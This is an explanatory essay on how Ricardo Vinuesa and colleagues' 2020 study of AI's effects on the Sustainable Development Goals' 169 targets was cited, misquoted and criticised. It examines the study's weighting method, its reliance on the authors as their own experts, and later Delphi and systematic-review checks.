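# How Ricardo Vinuesa's study of AI and the Sustainable Development Goals was received, cited and criticised

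## What the study asked and how it reached its numbers

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals that United Nations member states adopted in 2015 and undertook to meet by 2030. They range from ending poverty and hunger to protecting the oceans, and they are divided into 169 specific targets. In January 2020, Vinuesa, Azizpour and eight colleagues published *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, which they described as the first assessment of how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect every target. They found published evidence that AI could help achieve 134 of the targets and hinder 59. Writers on AI and development now routinely cite these two numbers.

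### The goals and their targets

The General Assembly adopted the goals without a vote on 25 September 2015, in the United Nations resolution *Transforming our world* (2015). The goals are broad. Goal 1 is to end poverty everywhere, and goal 13 is to take urgent action on climate change. The targets are narrower, and only some include a number. Target 1.1 is to eradicate extreme poverty, defined at the time as living on less than $1.25 a day, and target 3.1 is to bring maternal deaths below 70 per 100,000 live births. Target 1.b, which has no number, is to create "sound policy frameworks" that favour the poor. Many of the other targets labelled with a letter also concern policy, money or cooperation between states.

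Vinuesa and his co-authors looked for literature on each of the 169 targets. They did not use the indicators that statisticians use to track progress on the targets. The United Nations' *SDG Indicators* list now has 234 indicators. Trend data exist for 139 targets. According to the United Nations' *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026), 36% of these are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level.

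### The authors and their question

Ricardo Vinuesa, an engineer, was an assistant professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm at the time of the study. His current staff page at the University of Michigan, *Ricardo Vinuesa*, describes research on turbulent flows, such as those around aircraft wings. He led the study with Francesco Fuso Nerini, who analyses energy systems at KTH and had already mapped the links between energy, climate action and the goals. Hossein Azizpour and Iolanda Leite, from robotics and machine learning, and Madeline Balaam, from interaction design, were also at KTH. Sami Domisch worked at a freshwater ecology institute in Berlin, Simone Langhans at a climate research centre in the Basque Country and a zoology department in New Zealand, and Anna Felländer at the AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm. KTH's announcement, *How AI will affect UN goals for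 climate, development and global stability* (2020), gave prominence to the other two authors: Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and author of the bestseller *Life 3.0*, and Virginia Dignum, professor of AI ethics at Umeå University.

For each target, the authors asked whether there was "published evidence of AI acting as an enabler or an inhibitor". An enabler could help the world reach the target and an inhibitor could hold it back, and AI can be both for the same target. The authors did not ask how large an effect might be or whether AI had yet had any.

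AI has no internationally agreed definition, so the authors wrote their own and made it wide. They counted any software with at least one of six capabilities:

- perception, as in face recognition
- decision-making, as in medical diagnosis systems
- prediction, as in weather forecasts
- extraction of knowledge and patterns from data, as in finding circles of fake news on social media
- interactive communication, as in chatbots and social robots
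- logical reasoning, as in developing a theory from premises

Machine learning falls under this definition, but a forecasting program can qualify without it.

### From literature search to consensus

The study used a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements where direct measurements are lacking. The authors themselves served as the experts, which later drew criticism.

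The researchers first divided up the goals. Each goal had one or more main contributors, who made a first search of the literature, and some had additional contributors, who completed the analysis. The preprint, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2019), includes a table of who did what. Eight of the 17 goals had a single contributor and a single reviewer. For example, Vinuesa alone searched the literature on poverty, and Balaam reviewed the result. The goal on work and economic growth had a larger team, with Felländer and Fuso Nerini as main contributors, Azizpour as an additional contributor, and Domisch, the freshwater ecologist, as reviewer. Vinuesa was a main contributor on six goals and a reviewer on five others. Dignum and Tegmark did not assess any goals, but Dignum reviewed sections of the text, and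 Tegmark reviewed all of it and was the final editor.

The contributors accepted four kinds of source:

- published work on real-world applications
- published work on laboratory or other controlled settings
- reports from accredited organisations such as UN or government bodies
- documented applications at the commercial stage

The authors did not accept educated conjecture, real-world applications without peer-reviewed research, media reports or public beliefs as evidence. One published study was enough to record a link between AI and a target, although they cite several for nearly all targets.

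After the contributors finished assessing a goal, a reviewer who had taken no part in the first analysis went through their links and reasoning. The team tried to pick a reviewer whose expertise complemented the main contributor's. The contributors and reviewer then discussed and revised the assessment until they agreed. According to the preprint, this stage took about six months of regular meetings. In a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, *Opportunities and challenges of AI to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*, the team also recalled a series of workshops and said that deciding what counts as "relevant evidence" was one of the hardest parts of the work.

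### Evidence classes and weights

A single source could establish a link, and the sources varied widely in quality. To allow for this, the authors sorted every reference into one of four evidence classes, using the same process of review and discussion, and gave each class a weight.

| Class | Kind of source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sophisticated tools and data on the specific issue, with results that could generalise | 1 |
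| B | Data on the specific issue, but with limited scope to generalise | 0.75 |
| C | Anecdotal, qualitative studies | 0.5 |
| D | Purely theoretical or speculative work | 0.25 |

Class D fits a little awkwardly with the rule against educated conjecture. Presumably the rule excluded guesses that no publication supported, while published speculation could be included at the lowest weight.

Some targets had many references and others few, because the search was not exhaustive. Vinuesa and his co-authors did not want a target to score higher just because more people had written about it, so they counted only the highest weight in each direction. In their example, a target has one class B source for benefit and two sources for harm, one in class A and one in class D. It scores 0.75 for benefit and 1 for harm. The class D source does not affect the harm score, and more class D sources would not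 either.

This produces two sets of percentages. The unweighted share counts every target with at least one source for an effect as one. The weighted share counts the same target at the weight of its strongest evidence, so a target whose strongest evidence of harm is in class C adds 0.5 to the total for harm. Weighting doesn't remove any targets, because even the weakest class has a weight of 0.25.

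### The results

AI could help with 79% of all targets and hinder 35% by the unweighted count, or 71% and 23% with the weights applied. Vinuesa and colleagues also sorted the goals into three groups, based on the three pillars of sustainable development. The society group covers poverty, hunger, health, education, gender equality, water, energy, cities and institutions. The economy group covers work and growth, industry, inequality, consumption and production, and international partnership. The environment group covers climate, oceans and land.

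| Group | Targets | Helped | Hindered | Helped, weighted | Hindered, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) | about 77% | about 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) | about 55% | about 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) | about 85% | about 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) | 71% | 23% |

The paper doesn't give a count of hindered Environment targets. The figure of 8 comes from subtracting the Society and Economy counts from the total of 59. The weighted figures for the groups also come from subtraction, because the paper gives them as drops in percentage points.

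The two totals add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must carry both labels. KTH missed this overlap when it announced the study, saying that 134 targets could benefit while "another 59 goals would not". Target 1.1, on extreme poverty, has both labels. AI can help direct aid to poor areas by finding them in satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications that jobs require, which the authors reasoned would deepen inequality. Where they found no evidence in either direction, they left the target blank and warned that a blank does not rule out a connection.

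Most of the benefits the researchers recorded come from a technical improvement that removes some existing limit. Algorithms can spot oil spills automatically, which is relevant to the target for marine pollution, and neural networks can classify vegetation in satellite images to track the spread of deserts. Smart grids can shift electricity demand to when the sun shines or the wind blows. The harms more often come from gains being shared unequally. Smallholders may not have access to advanced farm machinery, and automation may move income from workers to the owners of companies. Energy use is another harm, and the researchers cited an estimate that information and communications technology as a whole could need up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030.

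The weighting shows that the benefits were better documented than the harms. Dividing the weighted share by the unweighted one gives the average weight of the best source per target, which is about 0.9 for benefits (between classes A and B) and about 0.66 for harms (between B and C). The evidence of harm was weakest in the Environment group, where the average was roughly 0.4, less than the weight of an anecdotal study. The authors acknowledged that they had no strong evidence for any of the harms in that group. Weighting also lowered the share for harms under two of the Society goals, by 43 percentage points for poverty and 35 for water and sanitation.

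The economy category showed the opposite pattern, with benefits falling by 15 points and harms by 10. The authors thought this was because economists had studied job losses closely, in response to public and political concern, but had fewer methods for studying long-term gains. They suggested that the overall pattern arose because AI research mostly uses quantitative methods, which would tilt the evidence towards positive effects.

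The 2019 preprint had slightly lower counts, 128 targets helped and 58 hindered, and no evidence classes or weights. Before publication, Vinuesa and colleagues added two benefits in Society, and four benefits and one harm in Economy. The Environment counts stayed the same, but the wording of one harm changed. In the preprint they wrote that they had "found" that better AI-derived information about ecosystems may drive over-exploitation of natural resources. In the published version they wrote that this "can be conjectured" and that nobody had yet documented it sufficiently. The preprint also opened with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of AI and left the list of six capabilities to the methods section.

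### The authors' conclusions and stated limitations

Vinuesa and colleagues did not treat their finding of more benefits than harms as a final judgement on AI, and they gave two reasons why the literature would favour good news. Researchers and companies have an interest in publishing positive results, and harms may take longer studies to detect, with few established methods for detecting them. A significant fraction of the positive studies also relied on laboratory work, limited datasets or prototypes, which makes it hard to infer effects in the wider world. The search found only a handful of applications in countries without strong AI research. Vinuesa's team asked funders and researchers to develop systems for local problems in poorer countries instead of transferring them from rich ones, and worried that commercial funding would neglect projects with social value but little profit.

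Vinuesa and his co-authors put "regulatory insight" before regulatory oversight. They argued that policymakers should understand AI well enough to write sound rules before regulating it, or the rules may do more harm than good. They wanted legislation on transparency and accountability, and a global debate on shared principles. Because an AI application could improve results on an SDG and still violate ethical guidelines, they recommended that projects aimed at the goals state explicitly which principles they follow.

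The limitations they stated are these:

- The analysis represents the perspective of its authors. They held that review by several people, multiple studies per link and discussion until consensus had kept subjectivity down.
- They may have missed relevant literature.
- Some effects of AI may not yet have any published evidence.
- The SDGs are a political compromise and may not capture all the complex interactions among targets, so the authors advised reading them together with other international agreements and as a complement to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

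## How the study was cited, and why so often

By April 2026 the study had roughly 2,800 citations. The exact figure, 2,766, comes from an aggregator's page for Vinuesa and colleagues. The page gives no date or index for the figure, but the data probably come from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. Totals vary by index. Scopus and Web of Science, the subscription databases that researchers mostly use for citation analysis, count only citations from the journals, books and conferences they select. Google Scholar also counts theses, preprints and other material it finds online, so its totals are usually higher.

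### Its rank among work on AI and sustainability

The best evidence of the paper's standing is its rank in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence of Things in Achieving Sustainable Development Goals* (Lampropoulos, Garzón and colleagues, 2024), where it was the ninth most cited of 9,182 documents, with 501 citations. Lampropoulos and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science for documents up to the end of 2022 that mentioned sustainability or sustainable development together with either AI or the internet of things (networks of devices fitted with sensors).

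The eight works ranked above the study were all older and had had more time to collect citations. The study averaged 125 citations a year, the fourth-highest rate among the 15 works that Lampropoulos and colleagues list. It had about 31 times as many citations as the average 2020 document in their collection, which had 16.

The collection is also very broad. The search returned 12,675 records, and removing 3,208 duplicates and 285 incomplete records leaves exactly 9,182, so the researchers don't seem to have excluded any as off topic. The two most cited works are surveys of 5G mobile networks and of connected devices in health care. None of the eight works ranked above the study is about the SDGs, so the study is the collection's most cited paper on the goals themselves.

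The counts of 501 and 2,766 probably come from different indexes, so the difference between them may not be due to growth alone. Still, the paper clearly accounts for a good part of its lead author's citations. Vinuesa (2025), in *List of Publications*, gave a Google Scholar total of 11,466 citations for all his work, most of which is on fluid mechanics.

### What researchers cite it for

Some research articles cite the study as a general reference for the idea that AI matters to development. *Deploying digitalisation and artificial intelligence*, a study of how scholars use these technologies in sustainability research, cites it for the argument that the goals can benefit from AI. Lampropoulos and colleagues cite it in an introductory passage about AI's role in the goals and the need for ethical standards. Neither passage mentions the study's counts of 134 and 59 targets, and neither would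 need much rewriting if both counts were wrong. Such a citation is little evidence that the citing author accepts the method or has looked at it. Teachers at Oxford have also used the paper.

Some authors misdescribe the study. In 2024, Schütze called it a "meta-study", which normally means a study that pools the results of earlier ones, often to estimate the size of an effect. Vinuesa and his co-authors didn't pool any results, and their percentages are shares of targets. The weights may cause the confusion, because a weighted share of 71% looks like the result of a statistical synthesis.

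Citation indexes count critics' citations in the same way as admirers', so critics add to the total too. One critic is Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian researcher who objects to assessing AI target by target without its social context.

Vinuesa has built on the study in *Artificial intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals*, a literature survey he co-wrote with Singh, Kanaujia and colleagues. It traces publication trends and the development of concepts in the field. In February 2025 he was still giving a talk under the original paper's title at ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain.

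Vinuesa extended the policy argument most directly in a 2021 article with Hoe-Han Goh of the National University of Malaysia. The 2020 paper had asked policymakers to understand AI before regulating it, but left open what they should regulate. Goh and Vinuesa argued that rules should address concrete applications of AI rather than the technology in general. They thought this would leave room for development and make the law easier to enforce.

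Goh and Vinuesa's proposal fits the 2020 paper's findings fairly well. The paper described satellite images helping to direct aid to poor areas, but also raised the possibility that better information about ecosystems could speed up their exploitation. A rule covering all image analysis would treat both uses alike. But the paper sorted its evidence by target, not by application, so it gives regulators little help in deciding which applications need rules first. It also didn't compare ways of regulating. The case for the proposal therefore has to rest on legal and practical arguments, with the counts of 134 targets AI could help and 59 it could hinder as background.

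### The two numbers outside research

Vinuesa and his co-authors presented their two numbers together. *Opportunities and challenges of AI to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*, on the Springer Nature site, gives both in the summary under its title. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, kept both numbers on an event page.

News coverage was less balanced. Science|Business' *Artificial intelligence is set to help achieve UN's sustainable development goals* mentions only the benefits in its headline, but the article also reports that AI developed without ethical scrutiny could contribute to inequality, political instability and hatred of minorities.

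*AI in Action*, a research brief that Gosselink, Brandt and nine other Google executives and research leaders published in May 2024, left out the 59 targets that AI may inhibit. It credited the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs with the finding that AI could "meaningfully enable 134 or 79% of the 179 SDG targets". The 179 is a slip, since there are 169 targets and 134 is 79% of 169 but only 75% of 179.

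The credit to the UN department is a more serious mistake, because a reader of the brief would reasonably think that the UN had made its own assessment. The note attached to the sentence cites only the paper by Vinuesa and his co-authors, none of whom wrote it for the UN, so the error was already in Google's text before others repeated it. How it got there is unclear. The Google authors may have confused the paper with a 2015 article by the same department on information technology and the goals, which they cite three notes earlier. The department may also have quoted the number somewhere, but it would then have been repeating a finding by university researchers.

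The wording also overstates the finding. "Meaningfully" suggests a sizeable effect, but the 2020 study did not measure how large the effects were. A few pages later Gosselink and colleagues write that AI "is driving progress towards all 17 SDGs", although their brief begins by reporting that only 15% of the targets are on track. Both statements could be true, since AI might be helping a little everywhere while other things go badly. The count of 134 targets can't show that AI is helping in this way, because it includes laboratory work and prototypes.

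The figure of 134 also covers little of the technology in the brief. The Google authors list six leading AI capabilities, including multimodal foundation models, which are large systems that can work with text, images and sound. The literature behind the figure dates from before 2020, so it provides little evidence about the benefits or harms of generative AI.

Gosselink and her co-authors say that their research "confirms this trend", because they and their partners found more than 600 cases of AI being used for the goals. That figure counts projects, not targets, so it goes up with each new project, even one that serves a target that already has dozens. Health alone had 125 of the cases, against 38 for education. A long list of projects is good evidence that people are trying to use AI for development, but it doesn't confirm that AI could help with 79% of the targets.

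The brief does mention the carbon footprint of AI and the concentration of its development in North America and Europe, and it warns that progress on the goals won't come automatically. But it doesn't connect these problems to the targets that AI might hinder. Its table of examples has a column headed "How AI could help" but none for harm. Under the goal on poverty, the brief lists automation as a source of growth and jobs, although Vinuesa's team had also recorded possible harms under that goal.

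The NonProfit Times, a trade newspaper, then repeated Google's sentence almost word for word in *85% Of United Nations’ Sustainable Goals Not Being Met*, but corrected the total to 169. Somebody probably checked the number of targets, which is easy to look up. The article still credits the UN department and, like Google's sentence, omits the 59. It doesn't mention Vinuesa or say that the same researchers also counted harms.

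### Why it drew so many citations

Nobody seems to have asked citing authors why they chose this paper, so explanations have to rely on timing and comparisons with similar work.

The study was well timed. According to the European Commission (2022), a global movement had formed around the idea that data and AI could help both to measure progress on the goals and to speed it up. The Commission dates the start of this movement to the years when the UN was still preparing the goals. The research literature then grew quickly. Lampropoulos and colleagues found 752 documents from 2018, 1,396 from 2020 and 2,243 from 2022. Documents from 2021 and 2022, the last two years of their collection, make up 44% of everything in it since 1989. Vinuesa's study was published in January 2020, early enough for these later papers to cite it in their introductions.

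Being early can't fully explain why the study was cited so often, because others were earlier. In December 2018, Michael Chui and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, published *Applying AI for Social Good*. They collected about 160 ways AI could benefit society and linked them to all 17 goals. They also discussed risks and the obstacles to carrying out such projects. Sætra thought their report was more balanced than Vinuesa's study and noted that it had received less attention.

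In the Google brief, Gosselink and colleagues give the study's figure of 134 targets in the text of their introduction. They credit the McKinsey report in a note, even though it is the baseline for their claim that use cases have grown by 300% since 2018, and they name McKinsey as a research partner in their methods section. James Manyika is an author of both the brief and the McKinsey report, so the difference was not due to unfamiliarity with the older work.

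The comparison with McKinsey weakens some of the obvious explanations. The McKinsey report was free to download, just as *Nature Communications* is free to read, and both studies covered all the goals. Vinuesa's team added an answer for each of the 169 targets. An author writing about fisheries, maternal health or tax policy could find the relevant target and cite the same paper as an author writing about AI in general.

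The place of publication probably mattered as well. Academics tend to prefer a peer-reviewed article to a consultancy's report, and the *Nature* name is prestigious. Part of the gap in attention may also come from how citations are counted, because Scopus and Web of Science are built mainly around journals, books and conferences and don't give a consultancy report its own record as they do an article.

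A second comparison is with another 2020 journal article, Margaret Goralski and Tay Keong Tan's *Artificial intelligence and sustainable development*. Both *Deploying digitalisation and artificial intelligence* and Lampropoulos and colleagues cite it together with the study by Vinuesa's team. Its title contains both of the main search terms, but it isn't among the 15 most cited documents in the Lampropoulos collection, the 15th of which had 398 citations. Unless the search missed it, an early journal article on the same broad subject could attract far less notice than the Vinuesa study. Goralski and Tan published in a journal of management education and had no count of all the targets, and the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered more.

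The pair of numbers is a convincing explanation for why policy and corporate writing cites the study. "134 of 169" fits into one sentence and sounds like a measurement. It also lets a writer skip the much harder question of how much AI helps. The Google brief and the newspaper article would have had little use for the paper without it. The evidence is weaker for academic citations, since the two research articles described above cite the paper without either number. A broad assessment in a well-known journal was enough for their purposes.

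Having two numbers probably widened the study's audience, because people promoting AI can quote the 134 targets it may help and people worried about AI can quote the 59 it may hinder, all from the same respectable source. Critics of the whole exercise also have a prominent study to criticise. This is an inference from a handful of examples, though, and testing it properly would require a large sample of citing documents, sorted by which numbers they use and why.

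The fame of the co-authors is the hardest explanation to test, because the citation data can't separate its effect from that of the journal or the subject. KTH named Tegmark and Dignum in its announcement, which the Environmental News Network also carried. Tegmark's name may well have brought the paper readers who would not otherwise have opened an article about development targets, but well-known people also write many papers that few others cite.

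The habit of citing the study may now sustain itself, whatever started it. Once a paper is the usual reference for a point, authors copy it from the bibliographies of articles they read, and not all of them go back to the original. That would help explain how a count of targets with published evidence could be described as a "meta-study" in one place and a UN finding in another.

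## Whether the literature search and the authors' judgement support the findings

Vinuesa and colleagues called their method expert elicitation, but much of the work they describe is a literature search. Researchers who elicit judgements should choose a wide range of experts and report how certain they are and where they disagree, while those who review a literature should search it thoroughly and explain the search well enough for others to repeat it. The study falls short of both standards. It is still a useful guide to the literature that eight researchers knew or could find, but the counts of 134 and 59 depend heavily on who searched and what evidence they accepted.

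### Who judged the evidence

The authors cite two guides to expert elicitation, Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) and a 2015 review by Butler, Thomas and Pintar of how researchers ask experts to trace the sources of intestinal infections.

Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, also gives advice in his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He says the experts should represent all the major perspectives in a field and state their uncertainty as probabilities, because words like "likely" are too vague. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability that "likely" could mean, their answers spanned four orders of magnitude. Morgan also prefers showing the range of experts' judgements to combining them.

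Vinuesa's team served as their own experts, gave no probabilities and reported only the consensus, so readers can't tell whether a contributor and a reviewer agreed on a target immediately or only after a long argument.

Morgan's demand for probabilities doesn't fit the study perfectly. *We’re only in it for the knowledge*, a paper on elicitation in environmental health, quotes a definition under which elicitation draws out experts' "published and unpublished knowledge". Vinuesa's team asked only whether published evidence existed, which is a yes-or-no question. But they still had to judge whether a paper on classifying vegetation, for example, counts as evidence about the desertification target, and how strong that evidence is. Two people could have made these judgements separately and reported how often they agreed.

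According to the preprint, Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini designed the study, coordinated the other authors, assessed and reviewed goals, and wrote the paper. Researchers who trace infections often separate the roles more strictly. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a review of methods in that field, describes an independent steering group whose members write the questions but do not serve as experts.

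*Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, a study in the United States, used a much more demanding formal process to select experts. Researchers invited 182 experts to apply, and 58 sent a CV and publication record and rated their own knowledge of each of 33 pathogens. Vinuesa and his co-authors describe no comparable check on their own expertise, saying only that they came from engineering and the natural and social sciences.

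In the preprint by Vinuesa and colleagues, the authors' expertise fitted some goals better than others. Fuso Nerini, an energy analyst, assessed energy and climate. But Balaam, from interaction design, assessed hunger, and Leite, from robotics and machine learning, assessed peace, justice and institutions. Health had a slightly larger team of Azizpour, Langhans and Leite, none of whom held a post in medicine. Eight goals, which contain 64 of the 169 targets, had only one contributor and one reviewer each. Balaam reviewed Vinuesa's work on poverty and education, and Vinuesa reviewed Balaam's on gender equality. Some of these assignments may have changed before publication.

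Convenience probably explains much of this, since an outside panel for 169 targets would have been expensive and slow. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* describes a similar choice by a Belgian team that assessed nine possible sites for research on pollutants in people's bodies. The team had planned to use outside experts, but its own natural scientists pushed to judge the public health and research questions themselves, arguing that they knew enough and that this would be easier. The paper calls the decision "a major move away" from valuing independent outside judgement.

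### How the authors searched

Morgan warns that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so anyone eliciting expert judgement should help the experts avoid overlooking evidence. Vinuesa's team used an "expert-driven" literature search "to support the identified connections" between AI and the targets. If they meant this literally, they thought of a connection first and then looked for a source. People who work with AI would then tend to find the applications they already knew about.

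The methods section gives no databases, search terms or dates, so nobody can repeat the search from it.

The search was not exhaustive, which probably affected the count of harms more than the count of benefits. The authors found benefits for 134 targets and harms for 59, so more searching could add a benefit for only 35 more targets but a harm for 110. They also expected a bias towards publishing positive results, which would leave fewer published harms to find. The figure of 59 is therefore more likely than 134 to be well short of what a thorough search would produce, although nobody knows by how much.

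Laboratory evidence is a bigger problem for the count of 134 targets. The preprint's examples are three papers, on predicting rice yields in a semi-arid part of India, classifying skin cancer from images and detecting price manipulation in a financial market. These techniques could be useful, but they won't reduce hunger, disease or fraud until farmers, doctors or regulators act on the results. Including such papers was reasonable, since Vinuesa's team asked about potential. But 134 is best read as the number of targets for which someone had published at least a promising idea, with benefits proven for only some of them.

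The rule against conjecture is compatible with evidence class D, which covers speculative work, only if the rule applied to the authors' own guesses and not to published ones. Even then, their list of acceptable sources would allow a speculative UN report but has no obvious place for a theoretical journal article.

Before publication, the authors downgraded one environmental harm, that AI may drive over-exploitation of ecosystems, from a finding to a conjecture. The preprint had cited a paper on models that predict where species live as evidence for it. By their own rule, the authors should have stopped counting this harm after the downgrade, but the number of Environment targets hindered by AI stayed at eight. Other sources may have supported a harm to the same target. If not, at least one of the 59 harms is a conjecture.

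### What counted as AI

The study counted software with at least one of six capabilities as AI. This broad definition avoids arguments about which techniques are "real" AI, and it doesn't go out of date when one technique replaces another. It also makes evidence easier to find for almost any target, because software that predicts or decides something is very common.

For example, on the target of conserving coastal areas, Vinuesa and his co-authors write that "machine-learning algorithms" can choose the best areas to protect. In the preprint, they cite a paper for this that uses integer linear programming, a standard method of mathematical optimisation that doesn't learn from data. The method arguably qualifies as AI under the study's definition because it supports a decision, but a reader who sees "AI could help" in 2026 will probably imagine something quite different.

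Bitcoin doesn't fit even the broad definition of AI. To illustrate the energy demands of large computing centres, the authors point out that Bitcoin uses as much electricity as some countries, and say this compromises the goals on energy and climate. But Bitcoin miners compete to solve arbitrary numerical puzzles by trial and error, which involves none of the six capabilities in the definition. In the published version, the authors changed the preprint's "new applications" to "cryptocurrency applications" but kept the example.

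Vinuesa and his co-authors may have meant Bitcoin only as a comparison, to show how much power computing can use. Their 20% estimate for information and communications technology covers far more than AI. Their concern about electricity use was reasonable, and later researchers have repeated it, but neither figure shows how much of the electricity AI would use.

A stricter study would count an effect only if AI were a main cause of it, meaning that most of the effect would disappear without AI. The paper's methods section has no such test. Bitcoin's electricity use would clearly fail it, and some of the economic evidence probably would too. The authors report that US salaries for people with graduate degrees have risen by about 25% since the mid-1970s, while the average high-school dropout's pay has fallen by 30%. They also compare Detroit's three largest carmakers in 1990 with Google, Apple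 and Facebook in 2014, which had similar revenues but a ninth as many employees. These changes began decades before AI was widespread, so AI can't have been their main cause, though both comparisons are good reasons to worry that AI will increase inequality.

The test would remove some benefits as well. A map of poverty made from satellite images helps poor people only if a government or charity sends aid, and a smart grid needs cables and storage as well as forecasting software. It is unknown how many of the 134 benefits and 59 harms would pass, because finding out would require rechecking the sources for every target.

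### The authors' defence

Vinuesa and his co-authors anticipated some of these objections. They used complementary reviewers, drew on several sources for nearly all targets and listed the study's limitations. For each target, they also published a list of references and, according to the preprint, a paragraph explaining their reasoning.

The published reasoning is the best part of this defence. Anyone who doubts a particular link can look it up and check the sources, which is more than many expert panels offer. Individual judgements can therefore be corrected, even though the search is hard to repeat.

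The use of reviewers from complementary fields is less reassuring. They may notice an unstated assumption or suggest an effect that the contributor missed, but a machine-learning researcher reviewing a climate assessment is unlikely to know which climate studies are missing. All the reviewers were also co-authors, so they had a stake in finishing the paper. Having several sources per target helps if one is wrong, but it doesn't correct a bias across the whole literature.

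### A panel of outside experts

Ametepey, Aigbavboa and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI in Sustainable Development Goal Implementation*, avoided relying on their own judgement by running a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They invited 32 people, of whom 12 took part fully, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Ghana and South Africa. Half of the 12 worked in academia, and three specialised in AI.

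The experts scored each goal and target from 1 to 10. Averages of 8 or more meant a highly positive impact, 5 to 5.99 a neutral one and below 3 a highly negative one. After two rounds of about a month each, the overall average was 7.88, up from 7.28. The experts were most positive about cities, industry and life on land, which all scored 8.9 or more. The goal on peace and institutions scored 5.45 and the one on partnerships 5.5, both in the neutral range.

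Ametepey and colleagues say that their result aligns with the 2020 study's finding that AI could help with 79% of targets. The two studies weren't independent, which weakens the support this agreement provides. Ametepey's team cited the 2020 study, built their first questionnaire from the literature on AI's contributions to the goals, and gave the experts presentations on possible uses of AI. The scale also allows only one score per target, so an expert who expects AI to bring both large benefits and serious harms to a target has to combine them into a single number. The scores therefore can't confirm or contradict the 2020 study's count of 59 targets that AI could hinder.

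The target scores also have serious problems. In the first round, 25 targets had averages below 5, meaning the experts expected AI to do harm. In the second round, all 25 scored at least 6.85. Target 1.b, on policy frameworks that favour the poor, went from 2.92 to 7.00. The second questionnaire had a space for the first-round average beside each target and asked whether the experts agreed with the majority. This should have kept scores close to where they were, so the large reversals are hard to explain.

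The first-round averages also repeat across unrelated goals. The first ten health targets have exactly the same averages, in the same order, as the ten education targets. For example, maternal mortality and primary schooling both score 8.46. Gender equality and water share their first eight averages. Twelve people judging each target separately would almost never produce this. The published tables may contain an error, or the experts may not have scored every target individually. Either way, the target scores are poor evidence for or against the 2020 study.

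### A systematic review

Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) provide a much better check in *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research*. They searched Scopus in January 2024 using published search terms for each goal and found 14,423 articles. They sorted these by citations per year, and two reviewers screened the abstracts, aiming for the 100 most cited relevant articles per goal. This left 792 articles, of which 393 were empirical and 399 were conceptual papers or reviews. The list of articles and the code are public.

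The results from Gohr and colleagues support several suspicions that Vinuesa and his co-authors had about the literature. Of the 291 uses of AI that Gohr's team classified in the empirical articles, 167 were forecasting or system optimisation, often for water, crops or energy. Most empirical studies were quantitative and covered the present rather than change over time. Ethical considerations were almost entirely absent. A search of such a literature will find many technical benefits and few social harms, much as Vinuesa's team did.

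The two studies differ most on poverty and partnerships. Vinuesa and his co-authors recorded that AI could help meet every poverty target. Gohr's team found seven reviews on AI and poverty but no empirical studies. They found nothing relevant on partnerships, the goal with the most targets, and left that goal out. They found only five empirical articles on gender equality.

This doesn't prove that the links in the 2020 study are wrong. Gohr's team required a form of the word "sustainable" and the term "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and kept only highly cited journal articles in English. A study can use machine learning to map poverty without mentioning either term. Vinuesa's team cited a 2016 paper in *Science* on predicting poverty from satellite images as evidence for target 1.1. Gohr's team acknowledges that its method may miss relevant articles, newer work and policy reports, but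 thinks the overall patterns would hold.

Still, the gap is a good reason to treat the poverty results with caution. If AI were an established tool against poverty, at least a few empirical studies should have been among the most cited work by 2024. The evidence for the poverty targets probably consists of scattered technical papers and arguments about what AI could do.

Gohr and colleagues provide little help in checking the 59 harms, because they reviewed how researchers apply AI and did not count the targets AI might hinder. They name energy use as a risk and say that the literature they reviewed has no substantial work on AI's power to control or disempower citizens. To check the harms, someone would have to search for them directly in fields such as law, labour economics and political science, where authors may never mention the SDGs.

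## What counting helped and harmed targets can show

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a political theorist, argued in 2021 that counting targets is a poor guide to AI's overall effect on development, however good the sources are. A thorough search by outside experts would remove many of the doubts about the evidence, but it would not address this objection. Sætra used the 2020 study's definition of AI and set out to build on its findings, but he thought it overstated the benefits and neglected the harms.

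### Sætra's objections

A target counts once as helped if there is a source for any benefit and once as hindered if there is a source for any harm, however small or large the effect. A program that speeds up a charity's paperwork would add one to the helped count, and a program that puts a tenth of a country's workers out of a job would add one to the hindered count. Sætra called this "more of a counting game" than an analysis of AI's impact.

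He is right that the numbers don't measure the size of an effect, although Vinuesa and colleagues never claimed they did. Readers go wrong when they treat the 134 helped targets and 59 harmed targets as amounts of benefit and harm. KTH, the study's own university, did something similar when it announced that "AI has a positive impact of 79 percent". The McKinsey Global Institute faced the same problem with its collection of AI projects. According to FBK Magazine, from an Italian research institute, McKinsey's researchers warned that the number of projects reflects where people happened to find uses for AI and doesn't measure its impact on the goals.

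Sætra also argued that proof that a tool can help often shows that it can harm too. Money launderers can use a model that detects laundering to learn how to avoid detection. A government can use software that tracks fish stocks to protect them, but a fishing fleet can use it to find the remaining fish and avoid inspectors. This is a good reason to look for misuse. But if every tool that someone could misuse counted as a harm, nearly all of the 134 helped targets would also count as hindered, and the labels would distinguish almost nothing. The argument is useful only with an estimate of who would misuse a tool and how much damage they could do.

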